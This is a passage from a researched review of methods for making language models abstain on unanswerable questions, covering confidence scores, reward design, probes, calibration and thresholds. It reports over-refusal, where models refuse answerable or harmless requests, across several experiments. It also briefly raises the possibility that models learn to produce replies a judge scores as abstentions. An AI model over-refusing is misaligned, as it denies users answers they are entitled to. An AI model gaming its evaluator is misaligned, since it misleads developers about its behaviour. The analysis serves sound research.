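Another method predicts correctness from the question without fitting anything to labels. Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, prompt the model to reply "Yes" or "No" to whether it can answer a question accurately. Instead of reading only the final probability of "Yes", they also calculate one from the hidden states of earlier layers and tokens, using the same output weights. Their score, called Internal Confidence, is a weighted average:

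$$\text{IC}=\sum_{n}\sum_{\ell}a_n\,b_\ell\,P(\text{Yes}\mid\mathbf{h}_{\ell,n}),$$

where *n* runs over the last tokens of the prompt and ℓ over the layers. The weights *a* and *b* each add up to 1 and fall with the squared distance *d* from the last token or layer, in proportion to *e*^(−*d*²). The last layer therefore has a weight of about 0.72, the one before it 0.27 and the next 0.01. The same holds for the tokens, so about 97% of the score comes from the last two layers and the last two tokens.

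Chen and colleagues fixed these weights in advance for all models and tasks. On one validation set, they found a better position on which to center the average, but using it would have required labels for each new model or task. The table compares the AUROC of Internal Confidence and of the final "Yes" probability alone, averaged over trivia, science questions and school math problems.

| Model | Final "Yes" probability | Internal Confidence |
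|---|---|---|
| Phi, 3.8 billion parameters | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 0.555 | 0.642 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 0.609 | 0.671 |

Averaging over layers and tokens helped the two larger models but not the smallest. Even 0.671 is a modest score.

The main advantage of Internal Confidence is speed. For Qwen on the school math problems, it took 0.3 seconds per question, while the eight methods that first generate one or more answers took between 9.8 and 180.6 seconds. Its AUROC of 0.668 was higher than that of all of these methods except the probability of the whole answer, which reached 0.685.

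Chen and colleagues' figures do not support their further claim that Internal Confidence is consistently better calibrated. For Phi, its average calibration error was 12.7%, compared with 7.5% for the final "Yes" probability. For Qwen on trivia, its error was 26.5%, compared with 3.5% for a plain average over layers and tokens. A developer who wanted to use the score as a probability would therefore still need labelled questions to correct it.

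Chen and colleagues describe their task as separating "answerable" from "non-answerable" queries, but their labels mark correctness, since a query counts as answerable if the model's most probable answer is correct. They tested only questions with clear answers and left out contentious ones, so they did not test unanswerable questions in the usual sense.

When confidence is low, the proposed system either searches for documents or passes the question to a larger model. On trivia, this saved computation by reserving those steps for the questions that seemed to need them. But unanswerable questions could also receive low confidence scores, and the extra computation would be wasted on them.

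## Training the model to abstain

Developers can train the model to abstain in its own reply, without a separate estimate of its confidence. The training determines how cautious the model is and can make the model refuse questions it would have answered correctly.

### Learning from examples of refusals

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer collects questions with the desired replies and trains the model to make those replies more likely. Some of these replies can be refusals, so the developer has to decide which questions should get a refusal.

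R-Tuning, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, uses the model's own errors to decide which questions it should learn to be uncertain about. The model first answers training questions with known answers. R-Tuning then trains it to answer with confidence where it was right and to express uncertainty where it was wrong. Mistral 7B gave the wrong birth year for A. A. Milne, so it would learn to express uncertainty about that question, while a model that gave the right year would learn to answer it. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) describes this as building examples around the model's apparent knowledge boundary.

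R-Tuning therefore relies on correctness labels. Teaching a model to recognize unanswerable questions requires examples with answerability labels.

Even a small number of such examples can matter. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, looked for the fine-tuning examples that most affect abstention. They used influence functions, which estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more. If *f* is the average log-probability of suitable abstentions on a set of test questions, the influence of example *z* is

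$$I(z)=-\nabla f^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z),$$

where ∇*L*(*z*) is the gradient of the training loss on that example, ∇*f* is the gradient of the behaviour, and *H* holds the second derivatives of the overall training loss. A positive value predicts that giving the example more weight will make the model abstain more. One such example asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the reply declines because she is fictional. An example with a negative value gives a vague comparison of two obscure pieces of music.

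Luo and colleagues then changed 2.5% of the training examples and retrained four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Doubling the weight of the selected examples, or deleting them, had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Replacing their replies with abstentions consistently made the models abstain on more unanswerable questions, and replacing them with replies that encourage answering made the models abstain on fewer. Rewriting randomly chosen examples changed abstention much less.

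The extra abstentions were mostly on questions with unknown answers or false premises, the two kinds used to select the examples. Abstention rose much less on subjective questions and on questions with missing context, so a developer probably needs training examples for each reason a question can lack an answer. Luo and colleagues found no substantial loss of precision, so the models did not simply abstain more on all questions.

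The same method had a clearer drawback when Luo and colleagues used it to strengthen refusals of harmful requests. In one model, the score on a test of such refusals rose from 0.792 to 0.880, but the score on XSTest, which checks for exaggerated refusals of harmless requests, fell from 0.516 to 0.252. They attribute this fall to over-refusal, but rewriting the same examples to encourage compliance also gave an XSTest score of 0.252, so over-refusal may not be the whole explanation.

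### What a reward teaches

Reinforcement learning requires only a way to score replies, not a desired reply for every question. Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several replies to the same question and a program or another model gives each one a reward. Training then makes replies that score above the group's average more probable and the others less probable.

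Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −*k* and an abstention earns 0. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward for answering is

$$p-k(1-p)=(1+k)\,p-k.$$

Answering pays when this is above zero, which means

$$p>\frac{k}{1+k}.$$

The threshold is 0 for *k* = 0, 0.5 for *k* = 1 and 0.75 for *k* = 3. Without a penalty (*k* = 0), a model with a 1% chance of being right scores higher on average by guessing than by abstaining.

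Every definite answer to an unanswerable question is wrong, so *p* is zero and any penalty makes abstaining score higher than answering. With *k* = 0, a false answer and an abstention both score zero, so training doesn't favour either. But a penalty only helps if the model can tell unanswerable questions apart from others. If it can't distinguish them from easy questions that it usually gets right, answering all of them will still score higher on average than abstaining.

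Terven and colleagues use an equivalent reward of 1 − τ for a correct answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The expected reward for answering is *p* − τ, so answering is better than abstaining when *p* is above τ. Dividing every reward by 1 − τ gives the first version, with *k* = τ/(1 − τ). At a threshold of 0.85, the penalty for a wrong answer is about 5.7 times the reward for a correct one.

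In an early experiment, they trained one version of Qwen3-14B with this reward and another with a reward that gave 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. They scored both versions with penalties for mistakes. The version trained with penalties scored 0.167 higher on TriviaQA and 0.309 higher on Natural Questions, but its score on Natural Questions was still slightly below zero, the score a model would get by refusing every question.

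A penalty can also have no effect on training. GRPO compares the rewards of replies within a group. If every reply is an answer, as always happens with a model that never abstains, changing τ shifts all the rewards by the same amount, and there is no abstention to reinforce. The value of τ does matter in a group with two correct answers, one wrong answer and one abstention. When τ is 0.6, the three answers average 0.067, so the abstention's reward of 0 is below average and training discourages it. When τ is 0.9, the answers average −0.233 and training encourages the abstention.

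### Reasoning training and abstention

Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers to math and programming problems, with no penalty for a wrong answer. Here *k* = 0, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Such training could therefore be expected to make models abstain less.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. The datasets include SQuAD 2.0, MuSiQue, KUQ and UMWP. The researchers made three others by deleting everything before the final question in math and science problems. Llama 3.1 8B judged whether each reply abstained, counting caveats and partial answers as abstentions. It agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample, so small differences between models mean little.

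Reasoning training lowered models' abstention rate on unanswerable questions by 24% on average. This figure compares two reasoning models with the chat models they were built from: DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. Abstention fell even on math and science, where reasoning training had improved accuracy. F1 also fell, so the drop was not only due to fewer needless refusals.

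Developers made both reasoning models by supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training with a reward. Tülu 3, a family of models, gives more direct evidence because its developers released a version from each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning and then training on human preferences raised abstention for most kinds of unanswerable question. The last stage, which rewarded the models for correct answers and for following verifiable instructions, lowered abstention. For questions with missing context, abstention had already fallen sharply during supervised fine-tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that this happened because the fine-tuning data contained too few such questions.

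As s1.1's reasoning limit rose from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy improved, but its abstention fell on UMWP and did not improve on the edited school math problems. The model often expressed uncertainty in its written reasoning but still gave a definite answer. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that reasoning models can recognize a problem as unsolvable and still not abstain.

A system prompt that described when to abstain made both reasoning and ordinary models abstain more often, with little loss of precision. Some of the lost tendency to abstain can therefore be recovered without retraining.

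The closed models in that study, such as GPT-4o and o1, are several generations old. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth et al., 2026) compared six pairs of newer open-weight reasoning and chat models with up to 32 billion parameters. The test used 500 questions from AbstentionBench and 500 from QuestBench, whose unanswerable items are school math problems with one value removed. The prompt warned that information might be missing. The chat models as a group did better at abstaining than at answering, but all the reasoning models did worse at abstaining, so the weakness is also present in newer models.

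### Rewarding correct abstention

If the training data has answerability labels, an abstention can earn a reward of its own. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, abstaining on an unanswerable question earns *b*, and abstaining on an answerable one costs *c*. Let *u* be the probability that the question is unanswerable and *q* the probability that the model would answer it correctly if it is answerable. Answering has an expected reward of (1 − *u*)*q*, and abstaining has one of *ub* − (1 − *u*)*c*. Answering pays when

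$$u<\frac{q+c}{q+c+b}.$$

The table gives this limit on *u* for three choices of reward. Above the limit, abstaining pays.

| Rewards | Model never right (*q* = 0) | Right half the time (*q* = 0.5) | Always right (*q* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *b* = 1, *c* = 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| *b* = 0.3, *c* = 1 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| *b* = 1, *c* = 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

With *c* = 1, a model that assigns probability 1 to a question being answerable gets a higher expected reward by guessing than by abstaining, even if its guess is very unlikely to be right, because abstaining lowers the reward by 1 and a wrong answer does not lower it. This reward trains the model to detect unanswerable questions, but not to abstain on answerable questions that it is likely to get wrong. Training it to do both would require penalizing wrong answers too.

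In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) used a reward of this kind to train Qwen2.5 3B, and added a point for following the required format. On an answerable question, a correct answer scores 1 and "I don't know" scores −1. On an unanswerable question, "I don't know" scores 0.3, and the model gets another 0.7 if it also explains correctly what is missing. One unanswerable problem is to find *x*² + *y* given that cos(arctan *x*) = *x*. To get the full reward, the model must point out that *y* is never defined. A small language model checks each explanation against a reference.

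The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 4,600 worked examples written by DeepSeek-V3, mostly to teach it the format and the explanations. They then trained it with GRPO on SUM problems, about 30% of which were unanswerable. Their test has about 2,900 questions, drawn from SUM and the same AbstentionBench tasks as the worked examples. The table gives percentages. The last column counts only unanswerable questions on which the model both abstained and explained the problem correctly.

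| Version | Correct on answerable | Refused answerable | Abstained on unanswerable | Correct explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| Five examples in the prompt | 50.4 | 23.2 | 59.2 | 44.4 |
| Worked examples only | 55.4 | 17.3 | 51.9 | 37.0 |
| Full training | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 55.1 |
| Full training, no cost for refusing answerable questions | 46.1 | 36.2 | 82.4 | 63.8 |
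| No unanswerable questions in training | 67.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 3.1 |

Training raised abstention on unanswerable questions from 9.4% to 68.1%, while refusals of answerable questions rose by only 1.6 points. Liang and colleagues conclude that the gain does not sacrifice performance on answerable questions. But the original model is an easy baseline to match, because it already refused nearly a fifth of these. Training without unanswerable questions almost eliminated such refusals and gave much higher accuracy. Compared with that version, the fully trained model gave 10.3 fewer correct answers and 9.6 fewer wrong ones per 100 answerable questions.

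How much this loss matters depends on how often users ask unanswerable questions. If 5 of every 100 questions were unanswerable, these rates imply that the full training would prevent about three answers to unanswerable questions and nine wrong answers to answerable ones, but would also lose about ten correct answers.

Removing the penalty for refusing answerable questions made the model refuse both answerable and unanswerable questions more often. The gap between the two refusal rates hardly changed, at 46.2 points without the penalty and 47.7 with it. The penalty therefore seems to have mostly changed how readily the model abstains, rather than how well it distinguishes the two kinds of question.

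For comparison, putting five examples in the prompt, one of them unanswerable, raised abstention to 59.2% without any training. Some of this gain may come from formatting, because only "I don't know" in the required box counts as an abstention, and the original model may have declined in other words.

The improvement was also smaller on unfamiliar questions. On Abstain-QA, a multiple-choice test not used in training, abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 30.0% to 40.1% and false refusals rose from 15.3% to 16.8%. On SelfAware, abstention rose from 82.3% to 91.4%, but without a false-refusal rate we cannot tell whether the model detected more unanswerable questions or just refused more often.

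### The share of unanswerable questions

The mixture of training questions can matter as much as the reward. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Silence Is Golden*, trained models on TimeQA, a dataset of questions about facts that change over time, each with a passage. One unanswerable question is who the actress Anna Karina's spouse was from 1966 to 1967. GPT-4o named Pierre Fabre, but Karina had divorced in 1965 and had no spouse in those years.

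They first trained their main model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, on reasoning written by OpenAI's o1, and then trained it with GRPO. The reward was 1 for abstaining correctly and 2 for a perfect answer, with one point for an exact match and one for word overlap. Answering an unanswerable question or refusing an answerable one earned no reward. The trained model matched the reference answer exactly on 43.4% of the easier questions and 35.8% of the harder ones, compared with 40.0% and 30.0% for GPT-4o.

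These scores combine answering and abstaining, and abstention improved less reliably. Compared with supervised fine-tuning alone, adding reinforcement learning made the model abstain correctly more often on the easier questions, but it also made the model answer more of the unanswerable questions among the harder ones.

Only 12.4% of the easier training questions were unanswerable, and the model largely ignored the option to abstain. When Zhou and colleagues raised the share to 50%, it abstained on everything. The reward may explain both results. If a share *s* of the questions is unanswerable, always abstaining earns *s* on average. Always answering earns 2*q*(1 − *s*), where *q* is the model's accuracy on answerable questions, ignoring partial credit for word overlap. Answering everything is therefore better when

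$$q>\frac{s}{2(1-s)}.$$

When 12.4% of the training questions are unanswerable, a model needs to get only 7% of the answerable ones right for answering everything to bring more reward than always abstaining, compared with 50% when half the questions are unanswerable. A model that cannot yet distinguish the two kinds of question can therefore get more reward by always answering or always abstaining, depending on the mixture.

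The ability to abstain also failed to transfer to SQuAD 2.0. The table shows how often models trained on the easier TimeQA questions abstained on the SQuAD 2.0 test, which contained 1,531 unanswerable questions.

| Model | Correct abstentions | Refusals of answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, original | 1,266 | 1,047 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 1,052 | 665 |
| After reinforcement learning | 11 | 4 |
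| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 193 | 19 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 1,062 | 330 |

Reinforcement learning stopped the small model from over-refusing by making it answer almost every question. Supervised fine-tuning made the larger model considerably better at detecting unanswerable questions, but it also made the model refuse 311 more answerable ones. Zhou and colleagues did not train the larger model with reinforcement learning, so it is unknown how model size affects that method.

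### Rewarding shorter reasoning

In the models that Tsvilodub and colleagues examined, the first mention of missing information came within about the first quarter of the reasoning on unanswerable questions. The researchers designed a reward that discourages the reasoning after that point. If the reasoning has *n* sentences and sentence *k* is the first to identify missing information, then

$$r=0.5+0.5\,\text{acc}-0.5\,\frac{n-k}{n},$$

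where acc is 1 for a correct answer or a correct abstention and 0 otherwise. A model that notices the gap in sentence 5, continues to sentence 20 and then abstains earns 0.625. If it stops at sentence 6, it earns 0.917. A correct reply always earns at least 0.5 and an incorrect one at most 0.5, so the model cannot gain by giving up accuracy for brevity. It could in principle gain by mentioning the gap later, but in practice the reasoning mostly became shorter.

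The experiments used three models with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, all trained on questions of which about 60% were unanswerable. Two other rewards served as comparisons, one for accuracy alone and one that also subtracted a small amount for every token above a minimum length. The table gives averages over the four models.

| Reward | Change in accuracy on answerable questions | Tokens of reasoning, unanswerable | Tokens of reasoning, answerable |
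|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 1,261 | 1,055 |
| Accuracy only | −0.02 | 1,170 | 1,068 |
| Accuracy and length penalty | −0.09 | 243 | 275 |
| Stopping after noticing a gap | −0.03 | 591 | 689 |

The new reward raised abstention on unanswerable questions by an average of 0.175 in the detailed results, though the paper's summary gives 14.7%. The other two rewards also improved abstention. The accuracy reward did so while barely shortening the reasoning, so the gain does not require shorter reasoning. The main benefit of the new reward is that it saves computation while harming correct answers less than a plain length penalty does.

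The accuracy column does not separate needless refusals from wrong answers, so the extent of over-refusal is unclear. The same language model judged replies during training and testing. Some of the measured improvement could therefore come from learning to produce replies that this judge classifies as abstentions.

### Training the model or selecting its answers

Terven and colleagues compared training a model to abstain with training a separate selector to decide which of the unchanged model's answers to show. All of their questions have answers, so the experiment tests whether a system withholds wrong answers, not whether it detects unanswerable questions.

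The researchers trained four versions of Qwen3-14B with reinforcement learning. The prompt stated a threshold τ, and in three versions the penalty for a mistake matched this threshold. The fourth used a fixed penalty of 0.75 regardless of τ. The selector was a fine-tuned copy of the same model that estimated whether a proposed answer was correct, a method similar to Kapoor and colleagues' confidence estimation. As an alternative requiring fewer resources, the researchers calibrated the original model's P(True) on 500 labelled questions.

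The table averages results for thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, which were not used in the reinforcement learning. The score is the average reward, so refusing every question scores 0. "Matching penalty" is the best-scoring of the four versions.

| Method | TriviaQA answered | Wrong among answered | Score | Natural Questions answered | Wrong among answered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.1412 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.2786 |
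| Reinforcement learning, matching penalty | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.0091 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.0225 |
| Reinforcement learning, fixed penalty | 46.3% | 31.0% | −0.0267 | 23.4% | 58.5% | −0.0769 |
| Calibrated P(True) | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.0242 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.0308 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.0425 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.0120 |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than calibrated P(True) and made fewer mistakes on them. Its advantage appeared in all three training runs. Reinforcement learning made the model much more cautious than the prompt alone did. None of the four versions of reinforcement learning was clearly better than the others, because the differences between them varied so much from run to run.

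Changing the threshold also had little effect on how often the trained models answered. When τ rose from 0.65 to 0.85, the share of TriviaQA questions answered fell by only 2.0 percentage points for the version with a matching penalty and 2.2 points for the version with a fixed penalty, while the selector's share fell from about 41% to 21%. A developer who needs different levels of caution for different users would therefore have more control with the selector.

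This does not show that selectors are better in general, because the reinforcement learning used 504 questions, while the selector learned from 8,000 answers to 2,000 questions. The selector still took less time to train, at about 0.6 hours per run compared with 2 hours for reinforcement learning. More reinforcement learning, or starting from a model that gave more varied replies, might have produced a better model.

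Automatic grading made all the methods look worse than they were. A reviewer checked 62 replies marked wrong and judged 40 of them correct. The sample was not random, so the true error rate is unknown, but the corrections barely changed the selector's lead on TriviaQA.

On Natural Questions, no method beat refusing every question. The selector ranked correct answers above wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.787, but Terven and colleagues had calibrated its probabilities on TriviaQA. At a threshold of 0.65, about 46% of the answers it released were marked wrong, whereas a well-calibrated selector would have kept that share below 35%.

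## What labels and calibration data each approach needs

A developer may need labels to build a score, to set a threshold for it, and to measure how often the resulting decisions are wrong. Even 8,000 graded answers did not give Terven and colleagues' selector a reliable threshold for Natural Questions.

### Label budgets

The table gives the kind and number of labels in experiments on each approach.

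| Approach | Purpose of the labels | Kind of label | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) from a prompt, Terven and colleagues | calibrating the score | correctness | 500 |
| Hint about abstaining, Slobodkin and colleagues | choosing the wording | answerability | 400 per dataset |
| Linear probe, Slobodkin and colleagues | fitting the probe | answerability | 800 per dataset, plus 200 for development |
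| Difference in means, Lavi and colleagues | calculating the averages | answerability | 1,200 per dataset |
| Difference in means, Lavi and colleagues | setting the threshold | answerability | 800 per dataset |
| Trained P(IK), Kadavath and colleagues | fitting the estimate | correctness | 30 graded answers per question |
| Fine-tuned confidence estimate, Kapoor and colleagues | fitting the estimate | correctness | about 1,000 to 20,000 |
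| Selector, Terven and colleagues | fitting the selector | correctness | 8,000 |
| Reinforcement learning, Liang and colleagues | teaching the format, then rewarding replies | answerability, with reference answers | about 4,600 worked examples, plus SUM problems |
| Two-threshold policy, Wagner | fitting, setting thresholds and checking | both | 240 or 300 questions per model |

Self-evaluation produces a score without labels, but choosing a cut-off for that score may require them. Wagner found that prompted P(IK) for Gemma 2 2B averaged 0.77 on answerable SelfAware questions and 0.24 on unanswerable ones, so a cut-off of 0.5 would have been a sensible guess. However, when he asked Qwen2.5-7B whether CREPE questions rested on a false premise, the average probability of "no" was 0.93 for sound questions and 0.84 for questions with a false premise. A cut-off of 0.5 would accept most questions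 of either kind, and it takes labelled questions to find out that a useful cut-off must be much higher.

Probes need labelled questions to find the answerability signal, even though it is already in the hidden states. Slobodkin and colleagues used 800 for each dataset and kept another 200 to compare design choices, such as whether to read one generated token or average over all of them. Lavi and colleagues use a direction instead of a classifier, but they compute its two averages from 1,200 labelled questions.

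These numbers are a poor guide to cost. A program can grade an answer by comparing it with a reference, so 30 correctness labels may cost less than one answerability label that three annotators have to agree on. On the other hand, a developer who switches models has to fit a new probe but can reuse the answerability labels, whereas getting new correctness labels means generating and grading new answers.

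### Errors in the labels

Lavi and colleagues examined 100 errors, all from questions on which the direction and the label disagreed. They attributed 53 to a failure of the direction and 26 to a wrong label. The 26% is not an estimate of how many labels are wrong across these datasets, because a wrong label causes a disagreement whenever the detector is right.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 questions, 30 of them wrongly labelled, and a detector has a 90% chance of correctly classifying any question as answerable or unanswerable. Its output will differ from the label on 97 of the 970 correctly labelled questions and on 27 of the 30 wrongly labelled ones. So 27 of the 124 apparent errors, or 22%, come from wrong labels, although only 3% of the labels are wrong.

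The 100 questions included 25 answerable and 25 unanswerable ones from each of two datasets, so they were not a random sample of the errors either. In SQuAD 2.0, the label was wrong for 5 of the answerable questions and 3 of the unanswerable ones. In Natural Questions, it was wrong for 7 and 11, respectively. If the same shares hold for all the errors that the directions made on their own datasets, roughly 2% to 3% of the SQuAD 2.0 test questions and 7% to 8% of those from Natural Questions have wrong labels, depending on the model.

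These estimates leave out wrong labels that matched the direction's predictions, perhaps because its training labels contained the same mistakes. Measuring the full error rate would require reading a random sample of all the questions.

Before using their dataset of 504 generated conversations, Kamiński and colleagues had eight annotators check it. The annotators gave 728 verdicts and found a systematic fault. Some details on the list of required information only confirmed what a reader would assume anyway, so a conversation could keep the label "unanswerable" after the user had given enough information. A second language model then removed these details from the lists, and the researchers dropped 81 conversations, leaving 423. Without this check, a detector that correctly recognized a complete request would have been scored as wrong.

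### Choosing a threshold

Lavi and colleagues choose their threshold using a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. They pick the threshold closest to the ideal corner, where the true positive rate is 1 and the false positive rate is 0. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on SQuAD 2.0, their threshold flagged 80.3% of the unanswerable test questions and 14.8% of the answerable ones, a distance of 0.25 from the corner.

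This rule doesn't account for how common unanswerable questions are. Half of the test questions were unanswerable, so 84% of the flagged questions were too. If only 50 of every 1,000 questions were unanswerable, the same threshold would flag about 40 of those and 141 of the 950 answerable ones, and only 22% of the flagged questions would be unanswerable. A developer who wanted fewer false alarms would have to raise the threshold and miss more unanswerable questions.

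Setting one threshold takes fewer labels than fitting thousands of weights, but a very small sample can give a misleading estimate of recall. If a detector's true recall is about 80%, an estimate from 400 unanswerable questions has a standard error of 2 percentage points. With 50 questions, the standard error is almost 6 points, so recall in use could easily be 10 points lower than the estimate.

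### Turning a score into a probability

A position along a direction has no natural scale. Platt scaling converts it into a probability by fitting a logistic regression with the score as its only input. For a score *s*, the formula is

$$P(\text{unanswerable}\mid s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+c)}},$$

where *a* and *c* are the two numbers that make the correct labels on a set of calibration questions as probable as possible. In the earlier example with two-number hidden states, the midpoint between the classes was a score of 3.9. If a calibration set gave *a* = 2 and *c* = −7.8, a score of 3.9 would become a probability of 0.50. The new question with a score of 5.0 would get 0.90, and the answerable question with a score of 2.0 would get 0.02.

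As long as *a* is positive, a higher score always gives a higher probability, so the ranking and AUROC stay the same. The constant *c* can move a question's probability from one side of 0.5 to the other, which temperature scaling can't do in a two-way choice because it only moves confidences closer to 0.5 or further from it.

Calibration needs questions that the probe wasn't trained on. The probe's scores are more extreme for its training questions than for new ones, so fitting Platt scaling to the training scores would produce overconfident probabilities. Kamiński and colleagues therefore used held-out questions to fit the scaling, and stopped the model from answering when the probability of missing information passed 0.5. In their single-question tests, the held-out questions came from the probe's training datasets, not the dataset under test. This avoids the need for calibration labels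 from the new dataset, but 0.5 may not be the right cut-off there.

Calibration also depends on the share of unanswerable questions. If half the calibration set was unanswerable but only 5% of users' questions are, a 0.90 probability that a question is unanswerable is too high. Multiplying its odds of 9 to 1 by 0.05/0.95 lowers the probability to 0.32. This correction assumes that answerable and unanswerable questions each have the same spread of scores as in the calibration set, which may not hold for a new kind of question.

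### A weak signal or a misplaced cut-off

A detector may fail on a new dataset because it ranks the questions badly, or because its threshold is wrong even though the ranking is good. To distinguish these cases, Lavi and colleagues kept each direction fixed and chose a new threshold using labelled questions from the new dataset. The table shows some results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct before and after the threshold was changed.

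| Direction from | Tested on | Unanswerable questions flagged | Answerable questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | MuSiQue | 97.9% → 76.7% | 83.6% → 22.8% |
| MuSiQue | SQuAD 2.0 | 18.5% → 78.1% | 0.4% → 13.0% |
| MuSiQue | RepLiQA | 37.0% → 91.0% | 0.1% → 9.3% |
| Natural Questions | MuSiQue | 96.0% → 95.8% | 71.8% → 70.7% |

In the first three rows, the threshold caused most of the failure. In the last row, resetting it changed almost nothing, and the result is as far from the ideal corner as flagging half of each class at random. The new threshold may be faulty, although a result like this would normally indicate a weak signal. Resetting the threshold for this direction also barely changed its results on SQuAD 2.0 and RepLiQA, and Lavi and colleagues report that the direction clearly separates the two classes.

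The same test on questions without passages found both problems. Resetting the threshold raised the F1 of the SQuAD 2.0 direction from 56.67 to 74.46 on SelfAware and from 45.97 to 61.85 on CREPE. The gains show that the old threshold was badly placed for both datasets, while the low final score on CREPE suggests that the direction carries only a weak signal about false premises. The improved scores depend on labels from SelfAware and CREPE, so they do not show how the detector would perform on a new kind of question without labels.

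Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* that probes can rank examples well but classify them poorly. They wrote short scenarios, each with a factual question, and added either a sentence with the needed evidence or an irrelevant one. They trained probes to tell the versions with evidence from versions with no added sentence. Within each scenario, the probes almost always ranked the version with evidence above the one with an irrelevant sentence. But with the training threshold, balanced accuracy on new scenarios was only 0.638 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.589 for Gemma 2 9B.

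A threshold chosen on other scenarios raised these figures to 0.898 and 0.920, probably because whole scenarios sit at different positions along the direction, so a cut-off that works for one can be wrong for another. A classifier given only the words of the context scored above 0.989 on this task after the same adjustment, so the experiment is better evidence about thresholds than about whether the probes detect answerability.

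### Cheap unanswerable examples

Deleting the passage from a reading-comprehension question is an easy way to make it unanswerable. In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested whether such examples are good enough for training a probe. They trained one set of probes on unanswerable SQuAD 2.0 questions with their original passages, such as a question about the Western Bloc paired with a passage about the Eastern Bloc. They trained another set on the same questions with the passages left blank, and used the same answerable examples for both. They then applied Platt scaling to both sets of probes, using one shared set of labelled questions with real passages.

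| Model | Unanswerable training examples | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | passage kept | 0.947 | 0.088 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | passage deleted | 0.923 | 0.106 |
| Gemma 2 9B | passage kept | 0.934 | 0.099 |
| Gemma 2 9B | passage deleted | 0.904 | 0.121 |

On new SQuAD 2.0 articles, probes trained on examples that kept their passages gave better rankings and better probabilities than probes trained on examples with the passages deleted. Changing the threshold cannot close the gap in AUROC. The probes trained on deleted passages still did fairly well, so examples that are easy to make may be worth using when real ones are scarce.

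That result still relied on real examples, which Zhang and colleagues used to choose the layer and calibrate the probes. Across the layers they tried, probes trained on deleted passages had an AUROC of 0.998 to 1.000 on other deleted passages, but 0.534 to 0.924 on real passages. Someone with only deleted passages therefore could not have identified which layers work well on real ones.

The advantage of real passages also depends on the method. For Gemma on SQuAD 2.0, deleted passages worked slightly better than real ones when the probe used the difference in means instead of logistic regression and was combined with the model's own probability of abstaining.

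They then used this combination, with probes trained on real passages, to decide which of the models' answers to keep. They chose each threshold on 128 answers to maximize the word-overlap score, and tested it on 11,873 SQuAD 2.0 questions. Gemma's score rose from 70.65 to 79.69. When they instead set the threshold so that the system answered at most 5% of the unanswerable calibration questions, Gemma's score fell to 60.19, because the system rejected exactly right answers to 3,078 questions, more than half of the answerable ones. Qwen2.5-7B scored 83.82 under the same limit. The same detector can therefore help or harm a system, depending on the goal used to set the threshold.

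### Certified limits on two kinds of mistake

Wagner allows his system to answer at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and at most 50% of the answerable questions that the model would get wrong. Within these limits, it should answer as large a share as possible of the questions that the model would get right. He calls this share coverage.

The system answers only if an answerability score from a probe and an answer-confidence score each pass their own threshold. Wagner uses both because confidence barely distinguishes unanswerable questions from those the model gets wrong, while the probe barely distinguishes the model's right answers from its wrong ones. P(IK) from a prompt could replace the probe, so no labels would be needed to train one, but labels would still be needed to set and check the thresholds.

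Wagner divided the SelfAware questions into three parts. He used one to train the scores and choose the thresholds, a second to check the limits, and a third to measure coverage. The check has to use separate questions because thresholds perform better on the questions used to choose them than on new ones.

If the system answers *k* of *n* unanswerable questions in the second part, the exact binomial upper bound at 95% confidence is the rate *p* that solves

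$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^{i}(1-p)^{n-i}=0.05.$$

At this rate, a count as low as *k* would occur only 5% of the time, so higher rates are hard to reconcile with the result. If the system answers none of 28, the equation becomes (1 − *p*)²⁸ = 0.05, which gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/28}\approx 0.10.$$

If the model answers one of the 28 unanswerable questions, the bound *p* is the solution to (1 − *p*)²⁸ + 28*p*(1 − *p*)²⁷ = 0.05, which is about 0.16. Qwen2.5-3B answered one, so it missed the limit of 0.15, although one question in 28 is only 3.6%. Rejecting two more unanswerable questions would have brought the bound just under the limit. The bound would also have fallen below the limit if the one question it answered had turned out to be mislabeled.

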